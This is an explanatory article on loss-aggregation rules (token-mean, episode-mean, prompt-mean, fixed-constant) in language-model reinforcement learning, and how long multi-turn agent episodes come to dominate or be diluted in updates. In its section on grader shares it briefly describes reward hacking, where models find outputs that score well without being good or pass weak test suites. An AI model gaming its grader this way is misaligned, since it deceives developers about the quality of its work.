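# Averaging the policy loss over tokens or over episodes, and how much long agent episodes weigh in reinforcement learning

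## What is loss aggregation, and why does the length of an episode matter to it?

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training a language model, usually a late one. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and every token the model wrote adds a term to the training loss. The optimizer needs a single number, so the training code must combine these terms. Loss aggregation is the rule for combining them, which may be to sum them, average them, or average them in stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists it among the questions that come up whenever someone implements a reinforcement learning algorithm for a language model.

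The aggregation rule matters mainly because attempts differ in length. Training runs now mix math problems, some of which take a model less than a thousand tokens, with software tasks that take dozens of turns. The rule then determines how much each kind of attempt affects the update to the model's weights.

### One training step

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final reward. Papers also call it a trajectory, rollout, response or sequence. In the training steps discussed here, the program draws a batch of prompts, and the model samples a group of episodes for each one. A grader gives every episode a reward. The program compares the rewards within each group and uses the comparison to compute a loss at each token the model wrote. It then aggregates these losses, and the optimizer adjusts the weights.

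The number and length of episodes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), sampled 64 answers per question and capped each at 1,024 tokens. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and university partners, used 512 prompts with 16 episodes each, or 8,192 episodes in all, with a limit of 20,480 tokens per episode. It split them into 16 updates of 512 episodes. If every episode ran to the limit, a single update would reduce about ten million token losses to one number.

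The grader is whatever produces the reward. The simplest kind is an answer checker. In *DAPO*, an episode earns +1 if its final answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a learned reward model, a second network that scores each answer. For agents, *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large training system, lists rule-based scripts, code sandboxes and language models acting as judges.

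A reward alone does not tell the optimizer whether to make an episode more or less likely, since on an easy prompt even a poor model collects high rewards. GRPO therefore turns rewards into advantages. For a group of $G$ episodes with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of episode $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct episode has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes episodes with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient from its rewards. *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps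 sampling until the batch is full again.

### From one advantage to a loss at every token

The policy-gradient loss in its simplest form, at the $t$-th token that the model wrote in episode $i$, is

$$\ell_{i,t} = -A_i \,\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the token, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything in the context between the prompt and that token. $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the token's probability in that context under the model with weights $\theta$. Lowering the loss raises this probability when $A_i$ is positive and reduces it when $A_i$ is negative.

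The advantage $A_i$ has no token index $t$, so every token of the episode is multiplied by the same value, whether it belongs to a decisive step or a useless one. Lambert calls this the bandit view, which treats the whole completion as one action with one reward. Other methods assign credit more finely. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, trains a separate value model to estimate an advantage for each token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates credit for each turn and then adjusts it among the turn's tokens. The shared advantage is the simplest case and makes the effect of length easiest to see.

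The loss for the whole batch is then a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} c_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in episode $i$, and $c_{i,t}$ is the coefficient that the aggregation rule puts on each token loss. The whole choice of rule sits in $c_{i,t}$.

Length matters because a model produces an episode one token at a time. The probability of the whole episode (given what the environment returned) is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. An episode of 50,000 generated tokens therefore adds a hundred times as many terms to the batch as one of 500. The code can leave those terms as they are, divide them by the episode's length, or divide them by something else. There is a case for weighting episodes equally, since the reward is for the whole episode, but also for weighting tokens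 equally, since the model makes its choices token by token.

In Lambert's example, a 5-token sequence has an average loss of 2.8 and a 10-token sequence has an average loss of 1.9. Averaging the two averages gives 2.35, while pooling all 15 tokens gives 2.2. The gradients matter here, and the difference between the two loss values is of little interest, because a policy-gradient loss does not measure error the way a prediction loss does. Averaging the averages gives each token in the short sequence twice the coefficient of a token in the long one, while pooling gives all 15 tokens the same coefficient.

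### A math answer beside an agent episode

In a plain math episode, the model reads a question, writes its reasoning and an answer, and stops. In an agent episode, such as fixing a bug in a code repository, the model writes a command, and the environment runs it and returns the output. The model then reads the output and writes another command, continuing until it declares the work finished or hits a limit. One assistant message and the environment's reply make up a turn.

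| | Math answer | Software agent episode |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1, or fewer than 5 with a tool | 30–50 |
| Text the model reads but did not write | the question | the task description, then file contents, command output and error messages |
| Typical grader | answer checker | tests on the finished patch |
| Reward | one, at the end | one, at the end |

The turn counts for software tasks and for math with a tool come from Gao and colleagues, who trained on both. Their other environments vary just as widely in length, from a single-turn game to a visual maze that takes 20 to 100 turns.

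Normally, only tokens the model generated enter the policy loss. Ren and colleagues define an episode as alternating observations and assistant outputs, with a single reward at the last assistant token. In their formulation, the environment's tokens are part of the history but are not actions. In code, a mask of ones and zeros removes the prompt and the tool output from the loss. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of stable training for agents, defines its token average over the unmasked tokens in the batch.

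This makes published lengths hard to interpret, because many of them count context rather than generated tokens. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), which traced agents working outside training, reports a mean context of 68,700 to 80,100 tokens on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, depending on the configuration. An unknown share of those tokens is file contents and command output. Turn counts can also be a poor guide to the number of generated tokens. Gao and colleagues found that on tasks with many turns, agents spend much of their computation rereading a growing history, while math tasks with few turns have longer chains of thought per action. So an episode of forty turns doesn't necessarily contain forty times as many generated tokens as a math answer.

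The limits that developers set give some idea of what agent episodes look like. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trained a software agent with at most 100 turns, 8,192 generated tokens per turn and a context window of 131,072 tokens. (Its method is an alternative to reinforcement learning, but the episodes look the same.) Sixteen full-length turns would fill that window, so the agent can use all 100 turns only if most of them are short.

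Even with these cautions, the spread in length is large. Gao and colleagues describe a production run on math and software-engineering tasks, using more than 3,000 GPUs, in which the average number of turns per task ranged from 1 to 48 and responses reached 46,000 tokens. In every step, the longest response was more than five times the mean length, and at most nine times. It is also not unusual for one model to go through both single-turn and multi-turn training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes single-turn reinforcement learning on reasoning alongside multi-turn training that included 90,000 code-agent tasks.

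### Where the choice came from

GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defined it in 2024, averaged the loss over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers, so a long answer counted as much as a short one. In March 2025, *DAPO* switched to averaging over all tokens because the old rule gave each token in a long answer less weight, whether the answer was good or bad. The same month, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by a constant instead of the answer's length.

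The division by length did not originate with GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found it in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although the PPO objective as stated in that paper contains no such term. The paper suggests that the practice may have carried over from pretraining, where every row of text has the same fixed length, so dividing by it does no harm.

### A different question with the same vocabulary

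Papers also use "token-level" and "sequence-level" to describe the importance ratio, which is separate from loss aggregation. Training often makes several updates from one batch of episodes, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that generated the episodes. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each term by the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones. It also clips this ratio, so that a term stops contributing to the gradient once the model has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours.

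GRPO computes one such ratio per token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a ratio based on a single sampled token adds noise and fails to make the intended correction. Their algorithm, GSPO, computes one ratio per episode, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This ratio makes GSPO "sequence-level", but its gradient still averages within each episode and then over episodes, as GRPO's does. The term "token-level" in *DAPO* refers to the aggregation of the loss, which *DAPO* changed while keeping GRPO's ratio per token.

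*RLAX* (2025), on large-scale training on Google's TPU chips, makes the separation explicit by writing each algorithm's loss with one factor for aggregation, one for the importance ratio and one for the advantage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also tests aggregation and the type of loss as two design choices. The separation is clearest in the first update after sampling. The weights have not yet changed, so every ratio equals 1 however the program computes it, apart from small numerical mismatches between the sampling and training software, but the aggregation coefficients already apply in full. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the level at which the ratio is computed would have made no difference in its runs.

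In practice the two interact. GSPO's geometric mean contains an exponent of one over the episode's length, which produces the average within the episode when the objective is differentiated. GSPO also clips whole episodes, while GRPO clips single tokens, and Zheng and colleagues measured a fraction of clipped tokens about two orders of magnitude higher with GSPO. A clipped episode adds nothing to that update, whatever coefficient the aggregation rule would have given it.

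### Why anyone would want shares by grader

A developer describing a model, or an outsider assessing one, may want to say how much of its reinforcement learning came from each kind of grader, such as answer checkers, test suites, judging models or learned reward models. The fraction that came from one kind of grader is its grader share.

Such a figure is useful because graders fail in different ways. *DAPO* avoided a learned reward model because models in training tend to find outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* adds that a learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, a concern that doesn't apply to a rule-based check of the final answer. Rule-based graders also have gaps, since a test suite passes any patch that satisfies its tests, even a faulty one. Knowing whether most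 of a model's training was graded by test suites or by a judge helps a reader decide which faults to look for.

But "most of its training" can be measured in episodes or in tokens. Gao and colleagues sampled their tasks uniformly, which evens out the number of episodes per task but not the number of generated tokens. A task's share of the episodes can therefore differ widely from its share of the tokens in the same run, and the aggregation rule determines which share is closer to the task's weight in the loss.

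## How much does a long episode weigh under each averaging rule?

An episode's loss weight is the coefficient that its average token loss receives in the batch loss. Let $\bar\ell_i$ be the average loss over the $n_i$ tokens that the model generated in episode $i$. Each of the four rules below puts one coefficient, $c_i$, on every token of an episode, so the batch loss takes the form

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\bar\ell_i, \qquad w_i = n_i\,c_i$$

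Each token in episode $i$ has weight $c_i$, and the whole episode has weight $w_i$. Unless all episodes have the same length, no rule can give every token in the batch the same weight and also give every episode the same weight. The advantage is part of $\bar\ell_i$ and does not affect these weights.

### The four rules

Take a batch of $N$ episodes for $P$ prompts, with $T$ generated tokens in all. "Batch" here means the episodes in one optimizer update, and each episode is one row. (Some training code cuts an agent episode into one row per turn, which changes $N$.)

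Token-mean adds up every token loss and divides by the number of tokens:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{T}, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{T}$$

All tokens weigh the same, and an episode's weight is its share of the batch's tokens.

Episode-mean averages within each episode and then over episodes:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{N n_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{N}$$

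Here all episodes weigh the same, and a token weighs less the longer its episode is.

Prompt-mean averages over all the tokens in one prompt's group and then over prompts. If $T_{g(i)}$ is the number of tokens in the group that contains episode $i$, then

$$L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{T_g}\sum_{i \in g}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{P\,T_{g(i)}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{P\,T_{g(i)}}$$

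Each prompt has a total weight of $1/P$, and its episodes divide that weight in proportion to their lengths.

The fixed-constant sum divides by a number $C$ that the developer picks in advance, such as the most tokens an episode may contain:

$$L = \frac{1}{N C}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{N C}, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{N C}$$

With $N$ fixed, a token's coefficient stays the same throughout training. The weights in a batch do not add up to 1, which matters when comparing batches.

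### Sixteen episodes under four rules

Suppose a batch holds eight 2,000-token answers to one math problem and eight attempts at one agent task. Seven of the attempts are 20,000 tokens long and one is 100,000. The math answers contain 16,000 tokens and the agent attempts 240,000, for a total of 256,000. Let the fixed constant $C$ be 100,000.

| | Token-mean | Episode-mean | Prompt-mean | Fixed-constant sum |
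|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest agent attempt, share of weight | 39.1% | 6.25% | 20.8% | 39.1% |
| Each of the other seven attempts | 7.8% | 6.25% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Each math answer | 0.8% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0.8% |
| All eight math answers | 6.25% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Coefficient of a math token | 1/256,000 | 1/32,000 | 1/32,000 | 1/1,600,000 |
| Coefficient of a token in a 20,000-token attempt | 1/256,000 | 1/320,000 | 1/480,000 | 1/1,600,000 |
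| Coefficient of a token in the longest attempt | 1/256,000 | 1/1,600,000 | 1/480,000 | 1/1,600,000 |

Under token-mean, the longest attempt has 39% of the weight because it contains 100,000 of the 256,000 tokens. Under episode-mean, it has about 6% because it is one of sixteen episodes. Under prompt-mean, it has 21% because the agent task has half the weight and the attempt contains 100,000 of that task's 240,000 tokens.

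Prompt-mean and episode-mean both give the math problem half of the batch's weight, but they weight the agent attempts differently. Under prompt-mean, the longest attempt outweighs each of the others five to one, as it does under token-mean. Prompt-mean keeps a long task from taking weight from a short one, but it doesn't even out the weights of attempts at the same task.

Lengthening an episode also changes its share differently under each rule. If the longest attempt ran to 200,000 tokens, its share would rise to 56% under token-mean and 29% under prompt-mean, but stay at 6.25% under episode-mean. Under prompt-mean, its share could never exceed 50%, its prompt's total weight. Token-mean has no such limit. Under that rule, the extra 100,000 tokens would also cut the math answers' share of the batch from 6.25% to 4.5%.

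### What the fixed constant changes

Within one batch, the fixed-constant sum and token-mean give each episode the same share of the total weight. Each rule divides every token's loss by one denominator, which cancels in the ratio of two episodes' weights, so $w_i/w_j = n_i/n_j$. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the fixed-constant gradient is $T/(NC)$ times as long as the token-mean gradient, which is 0.16 times in the example.

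The factor changes from batch to batch because $T$ does. Suppose the next batch contains sixteen math answers of 2,000 tokens and no agent attempts, so that $T$ falls to 32,000. Under token-mean, a math token has a coefficient of 1/32,000, eight times what it had in the mixed batch. Under the fixed-constant sum, its coefficient is still 1/1,600,000, so the weights in the all-math batch add up to 0.02, one eighth of the mixed batch's 0.16.

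Across the two batches combined, math answers receive 53% of the loss weight under token-mean and 17% under the fixed-constant sum, which matches their share of the tokens. Token-mean normalizes each batch separately, so the weights over a whole run depend on how the developer groups episodes into batches. If every batch has about the same mixture, $T$ barely changes and the two rules give nearly the same weights. If some batches are all math and others are mostly agent episodes, the rules can differ as much as they do in this example.

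The effect on the model's weights depends on the optimizer. AdamW, which *DAPO* and many other projects use, divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes, so a factor common to all batches largely cancels, but differences between batches still affect the updates. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses the generation limit as its normalizing constant. According to a comment in the paper's code, other constants also work but give a different gradient norm, which is consistent with this cancellation.

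The normalizing constant must also stay the same throughout training. In verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, the developer can set it. Otherwise, the code uses the width of the padded table of responses. The documentation advises setting a fixed value to keep the normalization consistent.

### Token-mean as a way of sampling episodes

Token-mean has a second description, which explains why a few long episodes can dominate it. Pick one token at random from the batch. The chance that it belongs to episode $i$ is $n_i/T$, which is exactly that episode's weight. The token-mean loss is therefore the expected value of $\bar\ell$ when someone chooses episodes by pointing at random tokens. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, write this as a change in the distribution of episodes. If the model produces episode $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)$ and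 length $n(\tau)$, token-mean behaves as though the probability were

$$p_{\text{tok}}(\tau) = \frac{n(\tau)\,p(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_p[n]}$$

Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. A survey that asks students how large their classes are overstates the average class size, because large classes contain more students to ask. In the sixteen-episode batch, the mean episode length is 16,000 tokens, but a randomly chosen token belongs on average to an episode of about 50,000 tokens.

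Fan and colleagues go on to measure how concentrated the weights are, using the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

The first expression equals $N$ when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single episode has all the weight. To see what it depends on, let $\bar n$ be the mean length and CV the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of length divided by its mean. The numerator is $N^2\bar n^2$. The variance of length is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the denominator is $N\bar n^2(1+\text{CV}^2)$. Hence

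$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+\text{CV}^2}$$

Fan and colleagues state the result for episodes sampled from one prompt, but the algebra holds for any set of episodes under token-mean. In the example, CV is about 1.46, so the sixteen episodes count as 5.1 under token-mean, and the eight agent attempts alone count as 4.5. For the whole batch, the definition by squared weights gives 11.5 under prompt-mean and the full 16 under episode-mean.

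The effective sample size measures exactly how concentrated the coefficients are, but it is only a rough measure of how noisy the update is. With an effective sample size of five, the token-mean update would be as noisy as one from five episodes if episodes were independent and the average gradient of a long episode were as noisy as that of a short one. But a long episode averages over more tokens, so some of the noise from individual tokens cancels. The noise from luck in the reward does not cancel, because every token in the episode shares the same advantage.

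The concentration also depends on batch size. Fan and colleagues sampled 64 episodes per step and split them into four updates of 16, the same number as in the example. *DAPO* used 512 per update. With the same spread of lengths, 512 episodes would count as 163, and no single episode could have close to 39% of the weight. Batch size doesn't change the split between tasks, so a larger batch with the same mixture would still give math 6.25%.

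### The case for equal tokens

In the example, episode-mean gives a token in the longest attempt a fiftieth of the coefficient of a math token. *DAPO* argues that such low weights teach the model too little from good long answers, which contain the reasoning patterns it is supposed to learn, and penalize bad ones too weakly. *DAPO* reports that excessively long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. Because episode-mean did not suppress these effectively, the randomness of the model's output and the length of its answers both rose in an unhealthy way. When all tokens have equal weight, a pattern that raises or lowers the reward is encouraged or discouraged equally in long and short answers.

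Adding the token-level loss to a recipe that already had three other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a math competition, only from 41 to 42. *DAPO* credits the change mainly with steadier training and healthier growth in answer length. These runs contained only math problems, so they are evidence about how to weigh long and short math answers, but not about how to weigh a math answer against an agent episode.

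### The case for a constant

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* starts from the objective, which is to maximize the expected reward. For one prompt $x$, the gradient of that objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[R(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

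Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled episode leaves the expectation unchanged, so an advantage can replace $R$. The gradient sums the token terms without dividing by length. Dividing by a constant would only rescale it, but dividing by $n_i$ changes what the model is trained to maximize.

Episode-mean averaging multiplies the gradient of an episode's log-probability by $A_i/n_i$, the episode's advantage divided by its length in tokens. Length, like reward, is a property of the finished episode, so by the policy-gradient identity this update maximizes the expected value of $A/n$, with the baseline and any scaling of the advantage held fixed. It therefore favors shorter answers among correct ones, whose advantage is positive, and longer answers among wrong ones, whose advantage is negative. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this the response-level length bias.

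This criticism applies only slightly to token-mean. Its denominator $T$ grows with the length of the episodes in the batch, so each token in a batch of unusually long episodes counts for less than it should. The problem is slight when batches are large and well mixed, because $T$ then varies little from batch to batch.

The paper tested its version, Dr. GRPO, by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on math questions. Responses kept growing after the reward had begun to level off with ordinary GRPO, but not with Dr. GRPO, which also gave substantially shorter incorrect answers on the evaluation benchmarks. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length term. That division gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always solves or almost always fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide,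 recommends making both changes when responses get longer but accuracy stays the same.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts that the length bias exists but argues that it does not greatly affect GRPO training, because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers are generally balanced within one step. It finds the bias more pronounced in GSPO, which clips whole episodes.

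### The case for equal episodes in agent training

Fan and colleagues adopted an algorithm that came with token-mean, but went back to episode-mean. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to locate, outline and count objects in images. The model could crop the image, search the web and use other tools, and could make up to 35 tool calls per attempt during evaluation.

One of their reasons is that token-mean concentrates weight in a few long episodes. Another is that an episode can grow because the agent searches again, inspects the same region twice, or repeats a failed action, and they see no general reason why such an episode should produce a larger update just because it contains more tokens. Third, token-mean enlarges the negative advantages of long, unsuccessful episodes. They support these arguments with algebra and report no run that compares the two rules on their tasks.

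Fan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from *DAPO* about much the same kind of episode, a long one full of useless material. Suppose the 100,000-token attempt failed because the agent kept running the same command. Episode-mean suppresses each token of the repeated command only a fifth as much as a token in an equally unsuccessful 20,000-token attempt, which is the problem *DAPO* describes. Token-mean suppresses both equally, but 39% of the update's weight then goes to one agent's loop, which Fan and colleagues want to avoid.

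The derivation for the constant is relevant to one part of their case. If the aim is to raise the average reward per episode, with each episode's reward counting equally, the correct gradient already gives long episodes more loss weight, because they contain more choices for which the reward is evidence. Treating the rewards equally then results in one episode having a weight of 39% and another 0.8%, so there is a general reason for the larger update, at least in expectation.

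The concentration of weight in long episodes is still a reason to use episode-mean. A gradient estimate can be right on average and still vary too much to be useful when each update uses sixteen episodes. Episode-mean introduces a bias towards short successes and long failures, but it limits each episode to at most $1/N$ of the weight. That trade-off looks better for small batches with very uneven episode lengths than for large batches, where the weight is less concentrated but the bias remains.

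Neither consideration determines how much math should count relative to agent work. The derivation takes as given the mixture of prompts that developers choose. A developer who wants each task to have a set share of the loss can use prompt-mean, or keep token-mean and change how many episodes of each kind go into the batch.

### Which rule is *DAPO*'s?

The literature has no settled names for these rules, and the confusion is worst for *DAPO*. Its printed formula divides by $\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|$, where $|o_i|$ is the length of an answer and $G$ is the number of answers to one prompt, and then averages over prompts. Read literally, this is prompt-mean. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* interprets it this way, calls it "prompt average" and uses it in its own recipe, but its review of earlier work calls the same rule "token-level loss aggregation". *Reinforcement Learning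 for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also divides by the total tokens in the group of answers to one prompt, and calls this "group length normalization".

*Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for reasoning models, describes *DAPO*'s method differently, as summing the losses over all tokens from all samples and dividing by the total token count. This is token-mean, which verl also computes by default, using the number of unmasked tokens in the whole batch. The library's aggregation function has no prompt-mean option. *DAPO*'s system is built on verl, so its experiments may well have used the batch-wide average, though *DAPO* gives only the formula for one group.

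| Rule | Option in verl | Name in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | Associated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-mean | `token-mean` (default) | token average | *DAPO*, as *Part I* describes it |
| Episode-mean | `seq-mean-token-mean` | sample average | GRPO |
| Prompt-mean | none | prompt average | *DAPO*, as printed |
| Fixed-constant sum | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | none | Dr. GRPO |

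When all groups contain about the same number of tokens, as they may in a run made up only of similar math problems, the two readings of *DAPO*'s loss give nearly the same weights. They can differ widely in a mixed run. In the sixteen-episode batch, the math answers get 6.25% of the weight under the batch-wide version and 50% under the printed formula. *DAPO*'s argument fits the batch-wide version better, since a pattern gets the same push in every episode only if all tokens have the same coefficient, and under the printed formula a math token in this batch has fifteen times the coefficient of an agent token.

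Other labels hide similar differences. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) groups *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO together as "token aggregation". This is accurate within one prompt's group, where both rules weigh episodes by length. Between prompts, however, *DAPO*'s printed formula gives every prompt the same total weight, while Dr. GRPO gives more to prompts with longer episodes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares a "token-level" with a "sequence-level" loss but uses a different kind of importance ratio for each, so a difference between the two runs could come from the averaging, the ratio, or both.

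## What counts as one episode when an agent acts over many turns?

Training code stores each episode as one or more rows. A row is a sequence of tokens with a mask that marks which tokens enter the loss, and the options with "seq" in their names average over rows. A math answer fills one row, so each row is one episode. An agent episode may fill one row or fifty, and episode-mean gives it the same weight as every other episode only if it fills one row.

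After the agent's last action and before the optimizer's update, the training code masks the environment's text, arranges the episode in rows, and splits the rows into micro-batches that fit on the hardware. Each step can change how much the episode weighs in the loss.

### Masking the tool output

*What Broke & Why* explains that the mask that removes tool output from the loss also covers retrieved passages, but not the model's own tool calls. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, applies the mask to the importance ratio as well. Without the mask, training would raise the probability of whatever the database returned during a successful episode, so the model would partly learn to reproduce the database's contents.

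*Tool-Star* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools and without the mask, and the reward soon collapsed to −1. This contrasts with earlier findings on models trained with a single tool, and *Tool-Star* suggests that feedback from several tools may make training much less stable.

Because the mask excludes command output, an attempt that wrote 20,000 tokens and read 80,000 tokens of output has the same weight under token-mean as one that wrote 20,000 and read nothing. With the fixed-constant sum, however, if the developer sets no constant, verl uses the table width, which includes the positions of masked tool output.

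### One long row or one row per turn

*Adopting the Trajectory Level Aggregation for Faster Training* (2025), from the agent-training framework Agent Lightning, describes both ways of storing an episode. By default, the framework makes one row per turn, so an episode of $N$ turns becomes $N$ rows. Each row contains the whole conversation up to that turn, but only the newest response has a mask of 1. The other mode merges the episode into one long row in which masked and unmasked stretches alternate. In both modes, every generated token enters the loss once.

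The long row takes less compute, because the hardware doesn't have to process the same history again for every turn. But merging the turns can fail, because the code has to find each response in the full conversation by matching tokens, and the same text can be split into different tokens. A model might write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer splits the finished text into "HAV" and "ING". Templates that format the conversation may also drop a marker at the end of a turn, and some agents delete their earlier reasoning from the history, so the stored response no longer appears in the next prompt.

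Agent Lightning reports the percentage of episodes that fail to merge. Longer episodes have more places where a mismatch can occur. If every turn had an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, about 5% of 5-turn episodes and about 40% of 50-turn episodes would fail to merge.

rLLM's *RL Algorithms for Agents*, the documentation of another training library, makes the choice depend on how the agent manages its context. A cumulative agent appends every message to one growing history. The library stores its episode as one row, masks everything the model didn't write, and applies ordinary GRPO. DeepSWE, a software agent, was the product of this method, and rLLM lists ReTool, Search-R1 and RAGEN as other projects that use it.

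A non-cumulative agent works from a summary or some other shortened state, usually because the full history would exceed the context window. Its turns have different prompts that don't extend one another, so each turn becomes a separate row. rLLM offers two ways to compute advantages for these rows:

- With advantage broadcasting, the library compares only the final steps of the episodes, using their terminal rewards, and copies each result to all earlier steps of the same episode.
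- With per-step grouping, every step has its own reward, and the library compares all first steps with one another, then all second steps, and so on.

Per-step grouping suits tasks in which every step is a new attempt at the same solution. It works less well when episodes differ in length, since the ninth and tenth steps of a ten-step episode have no counterpart in an eight-step one. According to its documentation, rLLM will soon drop this mode along with its older trainers. Broadcasting counts each episode's outcome once, however many turns it took, but it does not determine how much weight the episode's rows have in the loss.

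### How rows per turn change the loss weight

Suppose episode $i$ has $m_i$ turns, each stored as a row, and turn $k$ contains $n_{i,k}$ generated tokens. The batch then has $M = \sum_i m_i$ rows. The option `seq-mean-token-mean` averages within each row and then over rows:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{m_i} \frac{1}{n_{i,k}} \sum_t \ell_{i,k,t}$$

The coefficients within one row add up to $1/M$, so those of the whole episode add up to $m_i/M$. An option that weights episodes equally when each fills one row therefore weights these episodes by their number of turns, so "row-mean" is a more accurate name for it here.

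The sixteen-episode batch from the comparison of the four rules has eight math answers of 2,000 tokens, seven agent attempts of 20,000 and one of 100,000. If every agent turn contains 1,000 generated tokens, the seven attempts fill 20 rows each and the longest fills 100. The math answers add one row each, so the batch has 248 rows.

| Rule | Longest attempt, one row per episode | Longest attempt, one row per turn | All math answers, one row per episode | All math answers, one row per turn |
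|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-mean | 39.1% | 39.1% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| `seq-mean-token-mean` | 6.25% | 40.3% | 50% | 3.2% |
| Prompt-mean | 20.8% | 20.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed-constant sum | 39.1% | 39.1% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

Only `seq-mean-token-mean` changes, but it changes a great deal. A developer who chose it to protect the math answers from long agent episodes would leave them with about half the share that token-mean gives them. Dividing the episode's weight under row-mean by its weight under token-mean shows why:

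$$\frac{m_i/M}{n_i/T} = \frac{T/M}{n_i/m_i}$$

The right-hand side is the average row length in the batch divided by the average row length in the episode. The average row in this batch has 1,032 tokens and a math answer has 2,000, so row-mean gives math 0.52 times the weight that token-mean does. Compared with token-mean, row-mean favors episodes with many short turns.

It also shifts weight within an episode. A turn in which the agent writes a 50-token command has the same total weight as one in which it reasons for 5,000 tokens, so each token of the command has a coefficient a hundred times that of each token in the longer turn.

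The fixed-constant sum keeps the same shares within the batch, but a token's coefficient may vary between batches because the rule divides by the number of rows as well as by $C$. If the code counts each turn as a row, this batch has 248 rows and a batch of sixteen math answers has 16, so a math token's coefficient is 15.5 times as large in the all-math batch. With one row per episode, the coefficient would be the same in both batches.

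### When a summary splits an episode

An agent that works long enough fills its context window. Many systems then replace the history with a summary and let the agent continue, a step known as context compaction. The agent's later output follows from a different context than its earlier output, so the code can't store both in one ordinary row.

*Traverse* (2026), a paper on agents that search the web, notes that if compaction splits one episode in a group of $N$ into $K$ segments and leaves the others whole, the group yields $K+N-1$ training samples. If one of eight episodes is split into five segments, there are twelve samples, and under row-mean the split episode has 42% of the group's weight instead of 12.5%.

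*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents that write their own summaries as part of the task. The summary tokens enter the loss with the same final reward as the rest of the episode. The method allows at most three compactions, so an episode can consist of four working segments and three summaries. Row-mean would give such an episode seven times the weight of one that never needed a summary. It would also give summary tokens very large coefficients, because summaries are much shorter than working segments. Li and colleagues therefore use token-mean.

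They also sample only one episode per prompt and estimate advantages with a value model, so there is no group average for the extra rows to distort. On two coding benchmarks, two models trained with the method scored 4.9 to 6.7 points higher than the same models with compaction but without this training. The comparison covers the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging rule. Li and colleagues report that the method is used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

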